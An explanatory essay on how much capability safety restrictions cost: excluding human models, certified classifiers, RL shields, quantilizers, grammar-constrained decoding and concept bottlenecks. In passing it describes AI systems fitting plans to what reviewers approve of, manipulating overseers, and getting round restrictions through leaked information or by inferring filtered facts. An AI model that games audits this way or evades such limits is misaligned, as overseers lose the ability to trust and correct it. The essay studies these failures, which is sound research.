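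The whitelist is a hard restriction on the hypothesis class for one subject, people. Suppose the genie is planning a railway, and its only approved model of passengers is a formula for how many take the train at a given fare and journey time. It can fit the formula to ticket sales and forecast demand. But it can't represent passengers who avoid a station because the underpass feels unsafe, so its forecasts for that station will be wrong no matter how much data it collects.

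To enforce the whitelist, the genie has to recognise whenever it is modelling a person or something that people partly affect, such as traffic or prices. Developers could instead approve each new area of human modelling by hand. Arbital considers a system that tries to open a new area every second. If each check took a minute, 60 reviewers would have to be working at all times.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a looser proposal. They use "human model" for anything an AI learns from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, and for any imitation of human thinking. They ask researchers to put more effort into practical ways of building safe AI without human models, alongside existing work, but don't offer a design. Their reason is that nearly all the practical proposals at the time had human judgement built in.

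### The independent audit

Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers try it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking plans supported by arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that these plans are better evidence of a good design if the AI has no model of human judgement. An AI with such a model may have fitted its plans to what people approve of, and the developers can't detect this by asking themselves whether they approve. Similarly, a high exam mark is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if the student studied only past papers rather than the subject itself.

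Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about what persuades people, suppose they also approve 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

If the AI has learned what reviewers like and gets 80% of its bad designs past them, the chance falls to 0.53, so the developers learn almost nothing from the review.

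Leaving out human models only partly protects the audit. When reviewers reject a design, the developers change the AI and try again, and after many rounds they may produce a version whose flaws reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than optimisation for approval inside the AI. The audit also depends on good designs being reasonably common. If 1 design in 100 is good, an approved design has only an 8% chance of being good, even with the AI that knows nothing about persuasion.

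Developers can also make an audit more independent by changing the reviewer, for example to a simulation that measures journey times, because a well-written argument has no effect on its results. But people still have to decide what to measure, and much of what they value in a city is harder to measure.

### Bugs, manipulation and simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. Suppose a bug makes an AI minimise what it should maximise. An AI meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, which is harmless, but an AI with an accurate model of human wishes would pursue whatever people most dislike.

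OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug in a code change reversed the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the text natural, and the model kept writing fluently. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only when training had finished.

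A good model of human psychology would also help an AI predict what its overseers will overlook and how they will respond to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think a system that models people accurately is close to one that manipulates them. Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, doubted that the restriction would help much. He argued that if developers can control an AI only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with the AI and it will probably cause trouble anyway. This is a strong objection to using the restriction as the only safeguard. It is weaker against Kumar and Garrabrant, who want protection in case developers misapply a sound theory of safety.

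Another argument against modeling people is that sufficiently detailed simulations of them might be conscious, and an AI that predicts people this way might create and delete enormous numbers of such simulations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *mindcrime*. Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that even mundane tasks can require a model of a mind, such as reading the directions on a toaster oven and working out what their author meant. It is hard to say how much weight this argument deserves, because an efficient AI might not need such detailed simulations and nobody knows which computations would be conscious.

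### What the system would be unable to do

A system that doesn't model people needs its tasks specified in a form that doesn't depend on understanding people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that this makes such a system hard to use. Explicit instructions nearly always leave out something people care about. A transport-planning system told to minimise average journey time might close every quiet station, including the one outside the hospital. An AI with a good model of people would probably keep that station open without being told to.

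Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described the problem in terms of information. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can halve the number of options, so choosing one transit plan from a million takes about 20 such facts. If the AI can use only 10 of them, about 1,000 plans remain and it has no basis for choosing among them. More computing power doesn't supply the missing facts, so the restriction raises the minimum error the AI can reach on tasks that depend on human wishes.

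Excluding all information about people is probably impossible. A transit plan reflects where people live and when they work, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that copying some aspects of human thinking may be the best way to do certain jobs well. Yudkowsky's genie could also give little help with working out what people value, a central problem in AI safety.

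### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In a 2021 debate with Shah, Garrabrant gave a new main reason for the proposal. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to look inside a very capable system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or people, but saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. If so, a ban on all human modelling would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

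The main argument against the ban is that it also removes a safeguard. In the methods Shah favoured, people judge the steps of a system's reasoning as well as its answers, and training rewards the steps they approve of. The system learns something about its overseers from these judgements. A developer who wants to keep that information from the system has to train on results alone, and the system may then reach those results by reasoning that people would have rejected.

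Shah first argued that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task, so a physics system could have human overseers and still know little about people. During the conversation, Shah accepted that judging the steps adds a lot of human information in a subject like physics, perhaps ten times as much (a figure Shah made up on the spot). For sales or marketing it might add 1%, because the task is already full of information about people.

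Garrabrant agreed that training on results alone is dangerous, and wanted research on both approaches because their risks are so different. Shah thought a plan based on oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah also expected the restriction to fail at very high levels of ability. A system somewhat smarter than people might know too little about them to deceive them, but a far smarter one that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the world, including people.

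The restriction still allows some oversight. Developers could inspect a system's reasoning and shut the system down if they found a model of a person, as long as they didn't train it on what they found. They would lose the ability to correct its reasoning through training, which is a serious loss if the first attempt is unlikely to be right. Some oversight research instead adds human modelling. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour, because evaluators with mistaken beliefs give unreliable feedback.

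### A few decisive tasks

Yudkowsky responds to the loss of usefulness by arguing that the genie only has to do a few very important things, which Arbital calls *pivotal achievements*. Garrabrant gave an admittedly silly but concrete example, in which the AI invents a way to scan human brains. People could then run many copies of a human thinker on an enormous computer to work on problems that need human judgement. Garrabrant thought AI without human models was unlikely to save the world, but likely enough to deserve much more research.

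Shah objected that this assumes an unusual path of progress, in which the restricted system changes the world before anyone builds a more useful unrestricted one. That might happen if one group suddenly got far ahead of everyone else, or if very strong global coordination kept anyone from building unrestricted systems. People would also have to come up with the plan themselves, because the system couldn't predict how society would respond to its actions. Christiano likewise thought it would be "shocking" if developers accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety without exceptional coordination.

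Progress has not followed that path so far. Several companies have released models of similar ability, and language models could write persuasively years before they could do original science. A restricted system would have to catch up with these models in science without most of the text they learned from.

### Learning from human text

Language models get most of their general knowledge from text that people wrote, and knowing about the writer helps them predict that text. For example, a model continuing the record of a chess game between beginners has to predict their blunders. Further training on human ratings teaches the model what people approve of. InstructGPT showed that this training can make a model much more helpful, so modelling people is a large part of what makes today's systems useful.

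Filtering the training text can't prevent an AI from learning to model people, because nearly every document, including novels, court judgments and complaints about software, reveals something about how people think. A developer would have to replace most of the text with material such as physical measurements, formal mathematics and simulations. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

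Such a switch could multiply the compute needed by a very large factor, though the factor is unknown. Shah compared learning to reason without human examples to rerunning evolution, and expected that learning from people would nearly always be easier. Garrabrant was less sure that a system could learn so much from human reasoning.

### Systems that already come close

Shah cited AlphaFold as proof that an AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people. Its successor AlphaFold 3 and the materials model PET don't model people either. Leaving people out barely reduces these systems' capability, because knowing about people wouldn't help them predict where an atom will move. Laboratories can also check the predictions by experiment, so auditors don't have to rely on how convincing a prediction sounds. But each system answers a narrow type of question, and people have to decide which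 proteins or materials are worth asking about.

The strongest mathematical systems of 2026 are general language models that learned from human text, even though theorem proving might seem just as suitable for an AI that does not model people. A program can check a formal proof without consulting anyone, and this check serves as an independent audit because persuasion cannot get an invalid step past it. Where a program can check the output, developers can therefore leave the model unrestricted and still get much of the benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted from an audit. They don't get the other benefits of restricting it, since a model that can prove theorems and also understands people may still manipulate its users.

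At least one company is trying to build a much more general system without using language models. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver of the AlphaGo project, wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), which puts the company's value at $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls it an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners" that use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Whether such a system learns to model people depends on where it practises. A simulated chemistry laboratory need not contain people, but a simulated office would, and a system that had never practised around people would be poorly prepared for most office jobs.

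## What does it cost to allow only behaviour that meets a formal rule?

A formal rule is one precise enough for a computer to check, such as "the drone stays at least a metre from the wall". A developer can allow only outputs or actions that satisfy such a rule, instead of limiting what the system knows. The effect varies widely. Some controllers learn faster under a rule because they lose no time to crashes, but a system that has to do something people almost never manage may end up with a safety guarantee a million times weaker than its original one.

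### Classifiers that small changes cannot fool

Someone who can adjust the pixels of an image can often make a classifier change its answer, even though the image looks the same to a person. To rule this out, designers can limit the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between two inputs. If $F(x)$ is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible classes for image $x$, a constant of $L$ means that for every pair of images

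$$\lVert F(x) - F(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where the distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.

Suppose $L$ is 1, the winning class scores 0.9 and the runner-up 0.5. Changing the image by a distance $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $r$. That narrows the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$, which happens when one falls by $r/\sqrt{2}$ and the other rises by the same amount. The gap is 0.4, so no change smaller than $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$ can alter the answer. In general,

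$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Computing this certificate takes one run of the network. By contrast, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification of common unrestricted networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but it is usually large and nobody knows its exact value. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so three layers that can each double a distance can magnify it up to eightfold. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1, often with weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. The ordinary network's winning score led by 10.2, but a change to the photograph of no more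 than 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The Lipschitz network's answer was guaranteed to stay the same for changes up to 0.24.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

| Test | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
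|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with AI-generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 36/255 is small. It covers a change of 36 brightness steps (out of 255) in one colour of one pixel, or of about two-thirds of a step in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The best unrestricted networks correctly label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images and about 90% of ImageNet images. They also trained on at least hundreds of millions of extra images, so the restriction explains only part of the gap.

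Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that the hypothesis class isn't the problem, because limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 adds no approximation error in classification. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary classifier with constant $L$ by $L$ reduces the constant to 1 without changing which class scores highest for any image. As a demonstration, they trained a Lipschitz network to reproduce random labels on CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy. The restriction does add approximation error when the network has to predict a quantity.

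The lower accuracy of Lipschitz networks has been attributed in large part to the loss function used in training. Suppose a cat photo and a dog photo are 0.5 apart, and a network gives each photo one score, positive for cats and negative for dogs. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the scores can be at best 0.25 and −0.25. The standard loss converts a score of 0.25 into a probability of 56%, so it treats a correct answer as barely better than a guess. Training can then reduce the loss more by pushing easy photos further from the boundary than by getting hard ones right. Multiplying the scores by 100 inside the loss raises the 56% to nearly 100% and removes the problem. With a well-chosen multiplier, a small Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 without several standard training aids.

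But dividing the scores by $L$ also divides the gaps between them, so a network that copies an unrestricted one in this way may certify almost no robustness. Béthune and colleagues describe the multiplier as a way to trade accuracy against robustness. They explain why Lipschitz networks looked worse than they were, but requiring a useful certified radius still reduces accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is shrinking slowly as models and training sets grow. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of parameters about sixteenfold on a 400-class version of ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. According to work that Brau and colleagues cite, doubling the training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

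The method hardly applies to language models so far. In a Transformer's attention layers, the input determines the weights that then multiply the input, so a small change to the input can change the output by an unlimited amount. Researchers have built modified versions with a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, so if a network confidently mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, that answer will be certified too.

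### Shields for systems that act

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is a problem when an error can wreck the machine. A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the machine takes it. It computes every state the action could lead to, given disturbances up to a stated size, and allows the action only if all those states are safe and each leaves at least one safe action for the next step.

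*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose a drone's motor accepts commands from −10 to 10, the shield has verified those from −10 to 4 as safe, and the policy would choose 7.

- *Masking* lets the policy choose only from −10 to 4.
- *Replacement* swaps the 7 for some other safe command, either a random one or one from a simple backup controller.
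- *Projection* changes the 7 to the nearest safe command, 4.

They tested all three on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Unshielded policies kept breaking the safety limits even after they had stopped improving, while shielded policies never did. In the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward. When the researchers subtracted a small penalty each time the shield intervened, shielded policies did better than the unshielded average. They also learned as fast or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore.

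So the alignment tax in this benchmark was zero or negative, but the tasks favoured the formal rule. A drone that has to hover near one point gains little from dangerous manoeuvres, whereas a delivery drone might save time by flying close to a building.

Newer work also finds that shields help most when data is scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on fixed sets of recorded experience. Shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well with plenty of data, but the shielded ones needed less data to reach that level. In a version of Pac-Man, the worst shielded runs beat the average unshielded run. A literature review in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise concludes that masking consistently speeds up learning for robots, cars and traffic signals.

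Projection can make learning harder. In the drone example, commands of 5, 7 and 9 all become 4 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which command was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection also tends to leave the machine at the edge of the safe region, where it has few safe actions left on the next step.

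The larger cost comes from safe actions that the shield can't prove safe. Consider a car with a clear view of 50 metres, whose shield knows only that the brakes slow it by between 4 and 8 metres per second, every second. Ignoring reaction time, a car with speed $v$ and braking rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. The shield has to assume the weaker brakes, so it caps the speed at

$$\sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 50} = 20 \text{ metres per second}.$$

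If the brakes can actually achieve 8, the car could safely have done 28, and the trip takes 41% longer than necessary. The lost time can be recovered by measuring the brakes, but not by further training. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious shield could leave a car stopped at the roadside forever.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case of this, with shields built from samples of an unfamiliar environment. With too few samples, the uncertainty was so great that no shield could meet the required probability of staying safe. More samples reduced the uncertainty and made a shield possible.

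Computing the safe region is also difficult. With one widely used method, the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine, and more than four is impractical. Other methods scale better but can handle fewer shapes of safe region. The shield also needs an estimate of the machine's state with a known error bound, so a car's shield is only as reliable as the cameras and software that detect pedestrians. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields mainly to a lack of convenient tools. Better tools would help, but someone would still have to supply a model of the environment.

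### Quantilizers

A shield works only if someone can say in advance which actions are unsafe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, has published a proposal by Jessica Taylor for cases where nobody can. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market. The person who wrote its goal forgot to mention crashes, so the goal doesn't penalise causing one, and a powerful enough optimiser may find a plan that exploits the omission.

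Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the trades a human professional might make and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the highest-ranked ones whose probabilities add up to $q$, and picks one of these at random, weighted by their original probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top 10% of the professional's trades, measured by probability.

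Let $\gamma(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Actions outside the top fraction get a probability of zero. The others keep their proportions but now have to add up to 1 instead of $q$, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely. (An action on the borderline may get less.) Therefore $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

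$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the trusted distribution. The designers don't need to identify the harm in advance, as long as they believe the trusted distribution rarely causes it.

The price shows up on hard tasks. Suppose the professional would succeed once in a million tries and the quantilizer ranks successes first.

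| Fraction kept, $q$ | Chance of success | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 times the trusted level |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times |
| 0.000001 | nearly certain | 1 million times |

If the professional has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, the bound in the last row is a chance of one in a thousand. For a task at which the professional succeeds once in 20 tries, a $q$ of 0.05 is enough to make success nearly certain, and the bound loosens only by a factor of 20. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people sometimes do well, but offer little for the superhuman tasks that would make a very capable AI valuable.

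Drawing $n$ actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best gives the same guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$, because the chance that a given action appears among the draws is at most $n$ times its original chance. By this measure, the near-certain quantilizer is no safer than letting the professional plan a million trades and carrying out the one that scores highest. The quantilizer may also need about a million draws, which would multiply the compute required by about a million.

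The bound is a worst case, reached only if all the harmful actions are in the top fraction, as they might be if crashing the market is very profitable. If harm is unrelated to profit, expected harm doesn't rise at all. But the guarantee weakens quickly over many steps. A system that quantilizes ten successive choices separately, with $q = 0.1$ each time, can make a harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely. To keep the factor at 10, it has to treat the whole plan as one action.

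### Language models confined to a grammar

Programs that use a language model's output often need it in an exact format, such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. *Constrained decoding* guarantees the format, much as masking guarantees a safe action. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest.

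*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats may lower scores on reasoning tasks but can raise them on classification. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved on a medical diagnosis test when it had to answer in JSON, perhaps because the format limited the mistakes it could make.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that restricting a model's output format can limit the problems it can solve. The proof concerns whether any route leads from one place to another through a network of one-way streets. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to find the answer in a single pass through its layers. Any fixed number of layers is too few for a large enough map, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NL are equal, which researchers believe they are not. A suitable model with the same number of layers can solve the problem if it may write intermediate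 steps, because each new token gives it another pass.

The paper's fix, CRANE, lets the model reason freely until it writes a marker that precedes the answer, and only then enforces the grammar. The paper tests CRANE on mathematical word problems whose answers are formulas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the paper's nine models.

| Model | Answer only | Answer only, with grammar | Free reasoning | CRANE |
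|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The two answer-only columns are nearly the same. Adding the grammar didn't lower any of the nine models' scores by more than a point, so the loss in this experiment came from leaving out the reasoning. The repair has a drawback for someone who only wants short answers, since the smallest model wrote about 131 tokens per problem with CRANE and 25 with the grammar alone. It wrote only 2% more with CRANE than with free reasoning.

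*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six models with downloadable weights averaged 61.5% on tests of mathematics, science and logic when they could answer in any format. Asking for a specific format lowered the average to 57.3%, and enforcing it as well lowered the average to 55.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the loss therefore came from the request. Having the model answer in any format and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss but used about twice as many tokens.

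Some commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast (both from 2025), showed almost no loss. Their training may explain this, but an unfamiliar grammar can still lower a model's score sharply. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, its score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with phrases about how to solve the problem instead of solving it. It did fine in JSON, which its developers had probably trained it to use.

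*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) defends constrained decoding with a short proof. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and gives the right answer, 42, a probability of 60%, other numbers 30%, and phrases 10%. A rule that the answer must be a number masks the phrases, which raises the probability of 42 to $0.6/0.9 \approx 67\%$. Masking can never lower the probability of the right answer as long as the rule allows that answer. In the paper's experiments, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when both used the same prompt and format, with gains of up to 17.4%.

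This doesn't contradict the proof in *CRANE*. Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed and restrict only the answer, whereas the yes-or-no grammar prevents the reasoning. They say a rule that also restricts the reasoning could help or hurt performance. A developer who wants to lose as little capability as possible should therefore apply the rule as late as possible.

If a grammar contains no command for deleting records, the model can't delete any through that channel. But the grammar doesn't guarantee that the permitted commands are sensible. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of the "wrong answer, valid schema", an output that passes every format check but is false. It predicts that rigid formats will most hinder models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, for which getting the format right is a large part of the task.

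### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes guarantees of this kind for far more powerful systems. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that AI systems that could do as much damage should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to produce evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The paper also argues that systems with these guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them.

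A drone's shield is a small working example of the three parts the proposal requires. The equations of motion are the world model, the safe region is the specification, and the calculation of reachable states is the proof. All three are much harder to supply for a system that gives medical advice or runs a company. A world model would have to predict how patients or customers respond, and nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm" as a formula.

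A proof also applies only to the world that the model describes. The car in the earlier example can stop from 20 metres per second within 50 metres if it slows by at least 4 metres per second every second. On ice, it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and need 100 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct, but the car would hit an obstacle 50 metres ahead.

Machine-checked proofs used to take experts a great deal of time, but language models can now write them. A developer could have the AI submit a proof with every plan and automatically reject any plan whose proof fails.

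How much capability this recovers depends on why good plans fail the check. Some fail only because nobody has found a proof that exists, and better proof-writing would let those pass. Others fail because the world model is too vague. If the model allows that a car's brakes might be weak, no proof can show that 28 metres per second is safe, because under that model it isn't. To recover that plan, someone has to measure the brakes, and the equivalent measurements for a patient or a market may be impossible.

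The loss of capability should therefore shrink most where the world model is nearly exact. Software is the best case, since the rules of a programming language determine what a program does (apart from hardware faults). An AI that writes code could prove that the code never reads memory it shouldn't, though this would take some extra computing power. Proving that the code does what the customer wanted is harder, because someone first has to write down exactly what that was.

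## Can a restriction fail to make the system safer?

A restriction can reduce a system's capability without making it safer. A network can still pass along information that the restriction was meant to exclude. A model can infer facts that developers removed from its training data. And a system can become certain of a wrong answer because the right one lies outside its hypothesis class.

### Information that leaks through named concepts

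The original concept bottleneck design, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), has two parts. The first scores a knee X-ray for concepts such as "bone spurs", and the second predicts arthritis severity from those scores alone. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so the restriction seemed to reduce capability very little.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) offers a less welcome explanation, which is that the score for one concept can evidently carry information about the rest of the X-ray. The researchers trained networks that could use only one of the ten medical concepts for the X-rays. A predictor given the true value of a single concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. A network whose two parts had trained together had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50 with the same single concept,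 barely worse than the 0.42 it reached with all ten.

The first part of the system can pass extra information to the second through a concept score because the score can hold more than the concept needs. Recording whether a concept is present or absent takes one bit, while a 16-bit score can hold up to 16. When the two parts train together, training rewards the first for using the extra capacity to pass on whatever helps the second.

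The leak also appears without that reward. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and the second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

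The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. Suppose 9s usually score 0.03 and 0s usually score 0.001, because a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The second network can then take 0.03 as a sign that the digit is a 9, and therefore an odd number. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection that preserves some of the data's structure.

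Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled score to absorb the extra information, and also tried forcing the scores to be uncorrelated. Neither stopped the leak. Rounding every score to yes or no would help with the digits, but they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. (Sixteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 65,536 kinds of image.)

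A simpler fix is to train the second part on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use any other information in the scores. In the X-ray experiment, this brought the one-concept errors back up to between 0.58 and 0.79. With all ten concepts, the error was 0.44, against 0.42 for joint training, so the fix raised the error only slightly when the list of concepts covered the task well.

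Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025) tried a stricter fix for tasks where the list is incomplete. They added a penalty that pushes the score towards one fixed value whenever the concept is present and another whenever it is absent. To measure the leak, they chose features missing from the list and calculated how much of the uncertainty about them the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts explain. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with their strictest setting.

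| Images | Leak, ordinary | Leak, strictest | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

In the first two rows, the listed concepts carry little information about the answer, so nearly all of the original accuracy had come through the leak. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points and left most of the leak in place. A developer who finds that a restriction barely reduces performance should therefore check whether it restricts anything.

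*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict network identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a leaky one identified 73.3%. The leaky network had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside its concepts, but it predicted the concepts about as well as the strict one. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the strict network's top five. Its answers also improved when people corrected its concepts by hand. The paper calls this *benign leakage* and says it requires training the network to predict well after such corrections.

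That is a good case for leaky concepts as partial explanations. It doesn't help a developer who wants to argue that a system *cannot* use certain information, because 500 unlabelled numbers could carry almost anything. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but regards them as problems of neural networks in general.

A leaky restriction may still make harm more difficult. Predictions from the two digit scores were 69% accurate, whereas an ordinary network that sees the whole image gets nearly every digit right. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that the size of the leak depends on the network's design and training, so measuring it in one network doesn't reliably predict the leak in another.

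### Working out what was left out

Filtering has a similar weakness, because the remaining documents may together imply a fact that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown ones, and the researchers added noise to the distances. One distance places an unknown city somewhere on a large circle, a second narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually shows which point is correct.

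The researchers then asked the models what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models named the right city, such as Paris or Tokyo, 56% of the time. In another task, the training data contained only the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. In 22 cases out of 24, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave.

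In newer experiments, models generalized from narrow data to a whole outlook. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers that leaned left or right but were factually defensible, and its answers on criminal justice and the environment shifted the same way. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model that was trained on outdated bird names and then cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Developers checking this training data one document at a time would have no reason to filter any of it out.

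Reconstruction will probably get easier as models improve, because a better model detects weaker statistical evidence, has learned more related facts, and makes fewer mistakes when combining them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, though they caution that the two models may differ in more than size.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt measured a related ability, which is combining known facts without writing out any steps. One example asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such two-fact questions correctly, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. With three facts, the scores were 3.9% and 34%. Newer models did not always score higher (Claude Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5), and no model did much better than chance with four facts.

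Small experiments could easily miss this ability. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a very simple two-step inference from facts in the prompt began to appear only in the largest runs, which used 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were smaller and trained on about half as much text, so their failure to recover the missing biology is weak evidence of what a frontier model would do.

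The ability also has odd gaps. Models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) could not combine two facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine one such fact with a fact from their original training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models fail when the second step is unlike anything in training, even if they know both facts.

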